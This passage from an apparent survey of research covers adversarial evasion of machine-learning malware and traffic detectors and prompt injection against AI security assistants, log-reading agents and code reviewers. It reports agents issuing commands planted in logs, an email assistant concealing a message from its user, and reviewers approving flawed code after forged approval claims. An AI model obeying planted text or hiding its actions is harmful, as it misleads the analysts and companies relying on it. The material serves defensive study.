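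| Imports added | Malware still caught: chosen by the attack model | Malware still caught: most common in that kind of software | Malware still caught: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

The choice of imports mattered more than their number. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions, each with roughly 100 malicious test files, and results varied a good deal between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for the attack model at 20 imports. The detector chose the most probable of the six categories, without a fixed false-positive threshold, and was right about 85% of the time. This makes it hard to compare with a product tuned to raise very few false alarms.

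The paper calls this a grey-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows which measurements the detector uses and has similar training data, but does not have the detector's parameters. But the attacker also had the detector's full probabilities for every training file, about 2,660 of them, and used them to train the substitute model. The main results come from edited lists. The researchers built only ten altered files, which they tested on commercial products.

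### Tests on commercial products

In a well-known attack from July 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. They found that it was strongly biased towards files resembling a particular game. Adding selected text to a malicious file, which took little skill or effort, was enough to make the product accept it. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked for all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%.

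Cylance released a fix within three days. It added checks for manipulated files, limited how far a few features could dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still manipulate the remaining features enough to fool the detector in similar ways. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes such deception harder.

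Later work suggests that attacks which beat a research model often fail against leading products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, researchers altered malware with five automatic tools. Of 18,750 files that the EMBER classifier had caught, 98.4% got past it once altered, but most of the ten leading antivirus products the researchers selected resisted well. The paper also quotes results for one of the tools, which had evaded EMBER 54% of the time but commercial products only 2.3% of the time. Random changes evaded the products 11.7% of the time, so the tool had mostly learned quirks specific to EMBER.

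EMBER is also an easy target now. It recognised only 42% of the unaltered malware in that collection, while its 2024 successor recognised 98% and was much harder to evade. The researchers did not check that their altered files still worked, so some of the 98.4% may be broken.

Resistance varies between products and attacks, though. The same paper cites a tool that reportedly evaded two commercial products 93% and 99% of the time. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) tested five products with 1,000 malware samples, and every file that got through had changes in fewer than six blocks of its code. Dautartas and colleagues submitted their ten altered files, each with 50 added imports, to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, but at least 12 engines still flagged each file. VirusTotal results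 are an imperfect guide to the protection customers get, because vendors may run their engines there with different settings and without cloud-based analysis of the file's behaviour.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *BypassGym*, avoided this problem by installing six endpoint security products on Windows machines. They gave AI agents a ready-made remote-control program of the kind attackers use, and the agents had to package it so that the product would not stop it. They tested five inexpensive models with three such programs on each product, and the agent succeeded within ten rounds in 71 of 90 runs (79%). To count as a success, the program had to keep running for more than a minute, carry out a command and transfer files, a much stricter test than in most of the studies above. Without any work by an agent, the products stopped the programs in 15 of the 18 pairings of program and product.

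One product stopped 10 of its 15 runs, and another stopped none. Two of the models succeeded in 32 of 36 runs when given a collection of public evasion knowledge, but in only 22 without it. When the researchers replayed the 71 successful programs one to four weeks later, after giving the products a day to update, 62 still worked, so the vendors' updates had done little to stop them.

Yuan and colleagues counted a run as a success if the product did not stop the program, even if it raised an alert. In a company, that alert could reach the SOC and an analyst could isolate the machine, so the 79% is not the chance of breaking in unnoticed. It also doesn't measure the AI alone, because vendors usually combine AI with fixed rules and signatures of known malware.

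Public datasets are even less informative about layered defences. They contain separate pieces of attacks, such as files or recorded connections, whereas a real intruder may have to get past an email filter, an endpoint product, a network monitor and an analyst. An experiment on a single detector cannot show whether a change that fools it would also fool the next layer, or how many false alarms the detector would raise on the software a particular company uses.

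### Evading network detection with only a yes or no

In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that judge connections by the sizes of their packets and the delays between them. These detectors do not read the packets' contents, which makes them useful for encrypted traffic. The attackers knew nothing about the model or its training data. They could tell only whether their traffic got through, based on whether the other side replied.

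The attack first learns from public recordings what ordinary traffic looks like. It then changes the timing of malicious packets or adds dummy ones, and uses trial and error to learn which changes get through. It needed at most ten changes per connection, and its average success rate was above 96% across twelve types of attack and six research detectors. Flooding attacks, which need a high volume of traffic to do harm, kept almost the same volume. The researchers set each detector to the threshold with the best balance between precision and recall, so the results do not correspond to one fixed false-positive rate. They replayed public recordings in a laboratory and did not attack any live network.

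Transfer seems less reliable for network traffic. *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) attributes frequent failures to differences in how traffic measurements vary and depend on each other. The tests by Liu and colleagues also suggest that transfer is less reliable here. An older attack that relies on the measurements used by one of the six detectors succeeded only 27% to 58% of the time against the other five.

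### How much the detector's answers matter

An attacker may not need an API to copy a detector, because model extraction can start from a product's ordinary output. In 2019, Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters dangerous emails, wrote its scores into the emails' headers, the technical lines that accompany each message. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official record of the flaw, explains that an attacker could collect these scores, train a copycat model on them, and use what it revealed to write emails that would score better. The record gives no success rate.

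The main results look like this when arranged by what the attacker could see.

| What the attacker sees | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | Research detector of program behaviour (Digregorio and colleagues) | 57–99% of runs evade it |
| Scores for the training files | Research detector of imports (Dautartas and colleagues) | Share of malware caught falls from 87.5% to 30% with 20 imports |
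| Pass or block | Six research detectors of network traffic (Liu and colleagues) | Over 96% success on average |
| Nothing (transfer) | A second detector of program behaviour (Digregorio and colleagues) | 47–63% of runs evade it |
| Nothing (transfer) | Commercial antivirus products (an older tool, cited in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*) | 2.3% success on average |

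In the table, attackers who saw only a detector's yes-or-no answer did better than attackers who had the whole model. Access alone can't explain this. The targets, samples and thresholds also differ, so the table can't show how much access mattered. It does show that hiding the model and its scores is not enough to make a detector safe.

Yuan and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving two models different amounts of feedback about the same products. The models succeeded on their first attempt in 28 of 36 runs. In separate runs with up to ten rounds and only a pass or fail after each, they again succeeded in 28. When they also learned which checks had failed, they succeeded in 32. The four extra successes could easily be due to chance. The comparison with first attempts also favors detailed feedback, because the first attempts came from the same runs that later received it, so the number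 of successes could only stay the same or rise.

The 28 is probably the more important number. If most attacks succeed on the first try, the product's answers matter little to the attacker. Evasion is then quite different from exact extraction, which is considerably slower when the product hides its probabilities. An attacker who only wants to get one file through can often start from public knowledge of what works against similar products.

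### What the defences cost

**Adversarial training** means adding altered malware, correctly labelled, to the detector's training data. It works best against the kinds of change that the training covers. Liu and colleagues argue that training on slightly edited measurements would not stop their attack, because a few extra packets can change the measurements a lot. They recommend training on altered traffic instead, but did not test this. They tested a certified defence, which guarantees the same verdict as long as the measurements change by less than a set amount. Their attack changed them by more than that and still succeeded at a high rate. On some datasets, the attack was more successful with the defence than without it, probably because the defence adds random noise that made the detector less accurate.

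*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes another defence, which includes lowering the precision of the detector's input. The defence still let through 24.9% of attacks designed to keep the malware working. That would be a good result against an attacker with a single file, but a much weaker one against an attacker who can try many variants.

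Retraining takes computing time and a steady supply of altered samples, and it gives attackers a chance to corrupt the training data. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, mislabelled altered samples that made up 0.5% of the training data raised the evasion rate against the retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%. A company that retrains its detector on files from outside therefore has to check their labels carefully.

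Hiding scores is easy for the provider and makes the model harder to copy, but it also makes investigations harder for defenders, who need to know why a product blocked something. Yuan and colleagues point out that precise reasons also help an attacker plan the next attempt. A sensible compromise would be to show the details to the defending company's analysts and keep them out of anything a stranger can read, such as email headers. This won't help if the attacker can buy the product and read the details as a customer.

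**Query limits** have to be strict to make much difference. Against one of the detectors, the attack by Liu and colleagues reached 36% of its eventual success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000, so a limit of 1,000 would hardly have weakened it. The researchers say that this amount of traffic is below the level at which common products raise an alarm about scanning. A network detector could also block all traffic from the sender's address after a few suspicious connections, but many legitimate users may share that address. Query limits on a provider's service do nothing against someone who tests malware on their own copy of a product, as Yuan and colleagues did.

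**Detecting similar queries** would mean recording recent submissions and looking for a series of near-copies, which could indicate that someone is adjusting a file until it passes. Liu and colleagues did not test their attack against such a monitor. It would have to store customers' files, or at least fingerprints of them, and could raise false alarms about software developers, who routinely submit slightly different versions of the same program. The detector could also give suspected attackers some wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of the answers wrong, the attack's success rate fell by only about six percentage points. Making 30% wrong reduced it further, but a detector that did this to everyone would be useless.

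Combining detectors helps most when they use different features. Dautartas and colleagues' target combined four classifiers, but all four relied on the same list of imports, so additions to that list fooled the combination. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless files, with independent errors. If the pair flags any file that either detector flags, it misses only 4% of attacks but flags about 2% of harmless files.

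| When the company acts | Attacks missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm (only one installed) | 20% | 1% |
| Either of two detectors raises an alarm | 4% | about 2% |
| Both detectors raise an alarm | 36% | 0.01% |

Acting on an alarm from either detector cuts missed attacks to a fifth but doubles the false alarms that someone has to investigate. The 4% is optimistic because attackers can look for a change that fools both detectors. Fooling both is harder if one examines the file and the other monitors the program's network activity, because the attacker then has to disguise the program's behaviour as well as its contents. The CERT Coordination Center recommended this kind of layering after the Cylance case. It also advised makers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

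## Experiments with language models that read hostile evidence

An attacker has to change a program or its network traffic to fool a classifier. A language model also reads the text that comes with an attack, so the attacker can add a sentence to that text and leave the rest of the attack unchanged. Researchers have tried this on models that sort security logs, agents that can run commands, and AI code reviewers.

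### Instructions planted in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a simple SOC assistant. They assumed an attacker who can send requests to a company's public services but has no password and never sees the assistant's answers. They generated artificial log entries modelled on two public datasets. Each test used 80 harmless entries and 120 that showed attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to slip commands into a database. They added text to each malicious entry in one field that a real attacker would control, such as the requested web address or the name of the visitor's software.

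The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini and labelled the entry, summarised it or recommended a response. It had no tools, so an attack could only distort its output.

Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of added text. A direct override is a command to the model to ignore its instructions. Forged authority is a note, seemingly from the security team, approving the activity. Forged structure imitates the end of the log entry and follows it with a ready-made verdict. Disguised text is an override made to look like encoded data. Testing each kind with three jobs and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions.

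Direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled harmless, even without a defence, and disguised text failed at all three jobs. These failures show that the model could recognise the attacks in the logs, so the added text must have caused the errors in the other conditions. The table gives the share of malicious entries on which the other two kinds of text worked.

| Job | Added text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
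|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response | Forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Each figure comes from 120 entries, so differences smaller than about seven to nine percentage points may be due to chance.

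Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because a summary can mislead without stating anything false. The model has to decide what to mention and how serious to make it sound. Without a defence, forged structure led to a bad summary in 96% of cases, although the researchers counted no explicit "benign" labels among them. The summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A program that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these failures. (The count may be narrower than it sounds, since the one summary that the researchers print does say that the entry "has been classified as benign".)

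Limiting the model to a few fixed answers stops it from writing misleading text, but it can still choose the wrong answer. When the model labelled entries, forged authority worked 15% of the time with marked fields alone and 33% when the answers were also fixed. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forced choice between two labels makes the model defer more decisively to the forged note. They did not test this, and their description of the defence lists three labels, including "suspicious".

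Averaged over all jobs and all four kinds of text, the attacks' success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages understate the danger, because half of the attacks in them hardly ever worked, and an attacker would use the texts that work. For forged authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to just under 25%, and the keyword filter did about as well as the fixed answers.

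The experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, so it shows ways in which a SOC assistant can fail, but not how often a current one would. The study also illustrates how quickly such results date. The researchers built a simulated analyst from earlier findings, and it predicted that direct overrides would succeed at labelling 92% of the time when no defence was used, but the rate with the real model was 0%. Real logs could make the attack easier or harder, because logging software cuts off and reformats some fields. The results cover only malicious entries, so they don't show how many false alarms each defence would add.

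### Newer models and agents with tools

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs and error reports and can run commands to fix the problems they find. Shah used eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, and planted 32 texts, many disguised as routine repair instructions. Each text was run five times per model. The test system recorded the agents' commands without executing them.

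When their instructions allowed them to fix problems, the agents issued the planted command word for word in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of runs. GPT-4o did so in 52.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8%. Telling the agents to investigate but not fix anything brought the rate below 2% for seven of the models, but Llama still issued the command in 30% of runs.

Noticing an attack did not always keep an agent from issuing dangerous commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 72% of runs and never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19%. It issued none in 50 runs on harmless logs, so the planted text had probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 16% of the attack runs and 18% of the harmless ones, so its behaviour may have had little to do with the attack. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised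 a planted command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and issued the rest of the command.

Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of its runs on harmless logs. Some of those logs described repairs that someone had already completed. An agent that repeats commands from old logs can cause damage without an attacker. Shah's agents were test systems with unusually broad tools, but researchers have also found a log-injection flaw in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist.

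A public competition gives a better idea of what skilled people can do against stronger models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

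In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, text planted in a marketing email made an email-sorting assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and omit it from its report to the user. Such concealment would be serious in a SOC, where a busy analyst may read only the final report.

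These rates are hard to translate into the risk for one company. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages an outsider normally lacks. But the rates count every attempt, including those of beginners, so they understate what a persistent expert could achieve. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. The models date from 2025, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026.

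### False evidence without false instructions

Planted text can mislead a model without containing an instruction. If an attacker forges a log entry to show that an incident has already been dealt with, a model may stop investigating, and a filter that looks for commands would miss the entry. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) use the term "adversarial task contamination" for planted material that misleads an agent without changing its task, whether or not the material contains instructions.

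The researchers measured the effect of hostile evidence with hacking challenges, in which an agent has to break into a small website and find a secret string called a flag. They wrote the challenges themselves, so the models could not have memorised solutions. Each challenge had a clean version and several versions that each added one trap, such as a pointer to a fake administrators' page or a message that made a wrong result look confirmed. The website's real weakness and the correct solution were the same in every version.

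Six models tried 11 clean challenges and captured 41% of the flags. For the main trap experiment, the researchers used the three strongest of their five locally run models and reported results for the five challenges that models solved most often. Agents that found the flag despite a trap typically needed about 20 extra turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 extra reasoning tokens. Successful runs without a trap usually took 10 to 30 turns, so a trap could easily double the work. In a SOC, that would mean higher bills and slower investigations even if the agent reached the right conclusion.

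The effect on success varied much more across models. Gemma-4 31B still captured nearly all the flags it had captured before. GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two thirds of its successes to traps that offered it a false goal or a tempting dead end. GPT-5 also lost some successes, though the researchers tested it on only a few of the most damaging traps because of the cost.

Visiting a decoy did not always make a model less likely to capture the flag. DeepSeek-V4 Flash visited decoys in 57% of its trap runs, more than the other two models, but captured the flag in 87% of those runs and in 85% of the rest. GPT-OSS captured it in only 28% of the runs in which it visited a decoy, compared with 65% of the others, and it spent about 14 steps on decoys, compared with about four for the other models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on avoiding a decoy than on abandoning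 it. This is plausible, but comparing runs with and without decoy visits could be misleading, because an agent that is already stuck may be more likely to try a decoy.

The agents in this study were attacking websites, not defending networks, and nobody had warned them about traps. The researchers ran each combination only about five times, did no significance tests and did not check whether adding harmless text would also slow the agents down. The 20 extra turns are therefore a rough figure for these particular challenges.

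AI code reviewers, which approve or reject proposed changes to a program, face false evidence in a form closer to everyday defence. Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, reversed real security fixes to restore the old flaws, then submitted the changes to eight AI reviewers with various cover stories. Claims the reviewers could not check, such as colleagues having already approved the change, worked best. With that story, the weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the dangerous changes. Claims the code contradicted were less successful.

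The models reviewing the code could often detect the flaw but accepted the excuse for it. GLM-5 did worst when the description claimed prior approval, yet it rejected over 80% of the same code changes with other descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to fool. Melo and colleagues kept only changes that had already fooled at least one of two small models, so the rejection rates are for an unusually difficult set.

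Stronger AI reviewers are harder to deceive with words alone, but they can still misjudge the code. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) submitted changes containing 159 known flaws to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, with up to five attempts each. They counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and a working test showed the flaw was still there.

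| What the attacker revised | Approved by Claude Sonnet 5 | Approved by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in the code | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The description of the change | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| The code itself | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| The code, the description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% | Not tested |

The attacker who revised the code fixed whatever the reviewer had complained about but left another way to exploit the same flaw. In one case, the reviewer objected that visitors could reach files outside a permitted folder. The attacker added the requested check and the reviewer approved the code as safe, but links inside the folder could still lead to files outside it.

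Detailed feedback helped the attacker. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded 11.9% of the time when it learned only the verdict and 20.8% when the reviewer also gave the location and an explanation. Honest programmers also need those explanations, so Gong and colleagues suggest withholding them only once a security problem appears.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ten defences weaken when the attacker adapts to them. The agents did everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking. The researchers first used a standard attack text, then had it rewritten over six rounds by another language model, which was told only how often each version worked. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

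| Defence | How it works | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters incoming text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

With no defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time, so even the weakened filters gave some protection. A newer model can also make a poor defence look good. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so the defences could reduce that rate very little.

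Six rounds are not many, and a stronger attacker might do better. *The Attacker Moves Second* combined automated methods with human attackers and fully or substantially broke 12 published defences. But a failed adaptive attack does not prove that a defence is safe. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, tested its defence with an automated adaptive attack. In most set-ups the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not present this as evidence that the defence is robust.

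### Marking and filtering the evidence

The simplest defence is to mark which text is untrusted and tell the model not to obey it. In the SOC experiment, this reduced the success rate of forged authority on labels from 68% to 15%, but reduced that of forged structure in summaries only from 96% to 75%.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) gave four AI systems that look for flaws in code a stricter warning not to trust any comment they could not confirm from the code. The attacker could read each system's explanations and rewrite misleading comments in response. Without the warning, the attack succeeded against every system more than 90% of the time. With it, three systems still failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 42% of the time. The models often acknowledged that a comment was untrusted but relied on its claim later in their reasoning. These systems used small or older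 models. The same technique succeeded only 1.3% of the time against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, so a warning may work better with current models.

Filters are meant to remove dangerous text before the model reads it. Shah passed the 32 planted logs through several commercial and open-source filters. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught one and raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Amazon's did not inspect text returned by tools. The filters recognised the same planted texts when the surrounding log format was removed, so that format seems to have been enough to hide them.

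Two stricter filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the agents' success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they also deleted text that the agents needed.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru got much better results from a filter that checked whether the code supported each comment, regardless of how the comment sounded. A separate model removed every comment it could not verify, and fewer than 3% of the attacks then succeeded. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt the comments to the filter. The method would also be harder to apply to logs. A program still works without its comments, but a log entry may be the only record of what happened.

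### Checking answers and limiting actions

Ordinary code can check a model's answer before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets from their instructions, improving its method over hundreds of rounds. The researchers tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When a program checked the finished answers, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

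That task suits a program well because the program can be given a description of the secret. A wrong but well-formed verdict, such as "harmless", is much harder for a program to recognise.

For verdicts, a more promising idea is to make the model show its evidence. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the log fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. Golinelli and colleagues recommend that it find independent confirmation before accepting that a problem is solved. Neither group tested its proposal. A citation alone would not help much if the attacker wrote the cited field, so the analyst or a program would also have to check where the field came from. Melo and colleagues make a similar suggestion for code review: list the author's claims first, then test each one.

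Gong and colleagues did test reviewers that looked harder for evidence, using the 33 attacks that had fooled Sonnet 5.

| Reviewer | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the standard instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Sonnet 5 with an automatic code scanner | 20 | $50 |
| Sonnet 5, told to recheck all changes each round | 22 | $53 |
| Sonnet 5, told to check the underlying cause | 23 | $52 |
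| Sonnet 5, given a working test of the flaw | 29 | $73 |

The standard reviews of the same 33 cases had cost $12. Telling the cheaper model what to verify worked better here than switching to a more expensive one, and every reviewer still approved all 33 genuine fixes. Real reviewers would seldom have a working test of a flaw that nobody has reported yet. The gains may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers selected cases in which the standard reviewer had failed, and it might have caught a few of them on a second try.

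Another approach is to separate the model that reads hostile text from the part of the system that decides or acts. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested a version of this in which each system first analysed the code without its comments, then received that analysis in a second run with the comments included. The attack's success rate fell from 91% to 0% in one system, but only from 100% to 96% in another, where AI agents debated the first analysis and could overrule it.

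Separation could fail in a SOC for a similar reason. Suppose a model without tools reads the logs and reports to a second model, which has tools but never sees the logs. An injected command cannot reach the tools directly, but the second model has to rely on the report, and a free-text summary can pass on the attacker's false claim. A short form with fixed fields would pass on less, though the SOC experiment shows that the answers in those fields can still be wrong.

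The most reliable results come from using checks outside the model to limit what an agent may do. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, which compares each action with a set of rules and lowered the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, gave the best protection overall but reduced ordinary success the most on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini, so only some designs seem to give strong protection without a large loss of ordinary success.

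Progent's weak point is that a language model writes its rules. In tests by Progent's developers, attacks on this part succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, according to Narisetty and colleagues. A company could avoid the problem by having its own staff write the rules, but this would take more work and be less flexible.

Rules are easier to write when the task is precise. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17% of tasks when the user had specified everything, but on 54% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task, partly because they often limited the agent to reading when the user had not named an action. A request such as "Investigate this alert and do whatever is necessary" leaves the choice of action almost entirely open. A SOC could instead let the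 agent search freely and require a separate, specific order from an analyst before it changes anything.

The checks also have to continue throughout an investigation. Siu and colleagues point out that a single breach changes the context for every later step, so an action can look justified only because the agent accepted something false earlier. For example, if an agent has already recorded a forged statement that a server is infected, an order to isolate that server will seem to fit the investigation. A rule that checks only for that fit would allow the order, but one that traces the statement back to an outsider's log entry could stop it.

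## Studies of security analysts who work with AI

Many safeguards for AI defenders rely on an analyst who reads the model's report or approves its proposed action. These safeguards work only if the analyst notices when the model is wrong. Most studies of analysts have measured their speed, and only a few have tested what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

### Trials of speed and accuracy

Microsoft sells Security Copilot, an assistant that uses a language model to summarise incidents, explain scripts and suggest responses. The company's own researchers ran the main trials of it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave Copilot to a random half of 147 security professionals. The other half had the same Microsoft security software without it. The test environment contained a staged ransomware attack and a financial fraud carried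 out through a hijacked mailbox. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, compared with 9.07 for the others, a gain of 7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the questions about scripts. The Copilot users were about 23% faster overall, after adjusting for accuracy, but 26% slower at choosing a response. That task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open, which may explain the delay. Their summaries contained 6.95 of 15 key facts, compared with 4.67 without Copilot. However, the language model that graded the summaries did not check for unsupported claims, so invented details would not have lowered this score.

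Novices gained more. In a separate group of 149 people without security expertise, those who used Copilot were 35% more accurate and 26% faster than those who didn't. Copilot users estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about five minutes longer, partly because many of them gave up. Users' own estimates of time saved are therefore weak evidence. In a related Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), Copilot users were 35% more accurate and took 30% less time, but the participants managed devices and sign-ins rather than investigating attacks.

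Microsoft called the results for professionals "astounding" in a promotional leaflet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more skilled, but Microsoft chose the tasks and how they were graded. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot does, and that the professionals had to work without their usual tools.

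### Working SOCs

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), also at Microsoft, studied live work in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. Using records of 95,522 incidents, they compared how the average time to close an incident changed at 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot and at 88 similar ones that had not, and attributed the difference to Copilot. They found no clear difference in the first two months and a 30% reduction in the third, which was only just statistically significant.

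This study is weaker evidence of cause than a trial because the organisations themselves decided whether to adopt Copilot. If an organisation bought it in the same month that it hired more analysts, the estimated effect of Copilot would include the effect of the new staff. The researchers matched organisations by industry, country and software licences, but could not see changes in budgets or training. They also expect that the organisations with most to gain bought Copilot first, so others might gain less. They measured only the average time between opening and closing an incident, so an analyst who wrongly dismissed an attack after two minutes would improve the result.

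*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 during their work between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically what a command found in the logs would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11% were about code and scripts. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. The researchers conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context and kept the decisions for themselves. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO (2025), which analysed the data, plans a follow-up study of two years of queries.

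The low figure may have other causes. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often lacked the context for a verdict. Analysts might ask for verdicts much more often if the model could search the SIEM. Answers to neutral questions could also contain a judgement, because when an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. The participants were volunteers, 34 of the 45 used the model little, and the study did not measure whether their decisions improved.

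In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the assistant did more of the work, gathering the evidence and drafting the report. Analysts reused its output in the closing report in over 90% of cases. The researchers put the time saving for the heaviest users at 30 to 50%, based on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. They believe analysts accepted the output because it was easy to verify. The assistant presented its evidence as a human analyst would and attached screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Still, the high rate of reuse could mean either that the reports were good or that analysts had stopped checking them.

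### When the AI gives wrong advice

Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines in a summary of earlier research. In errors of commission, people follow incorrect advice. In errors of omission, they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A SOC might isolate a healthy server because the AI raised a false alarm, or dismiss a real attack because the AI did not flag it.

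The best evidence on security analysts comes from another Microsoft trial. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional analysts to label 25 emails each as malicious or harmless. Microsoft employees had reported the emails as suspicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group of 52 worked without AI. The remaining 59 received the emails with those the agent judged malicious at the top, but did not know that an AI was involved.

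The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each set. One was a false alarm. The other was a verdict of "not malicious" on a malicious email, with reasons suited to a harmless email of the same kind.

| | Analysts who saw the AI's verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the AI wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Agreed with a planted false alarm | 54% | 48% |
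| Raised a false alarm about an email that the AI rightly cleared | 14% | 35% |
| Recognised a malicious email that the AI rightly flagged | 88% | 82% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, analysts were nearly three times as likely to miss it. The planted false alarms had no clear effect, since the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Bono writes in the summary that analysts were not prone to "rubber-stamping" the agent's verdicts that activity was malicious. This fits the data, but it doesn't cover the wrong all-clears, which an attacker could try to cause with a prompt injection.

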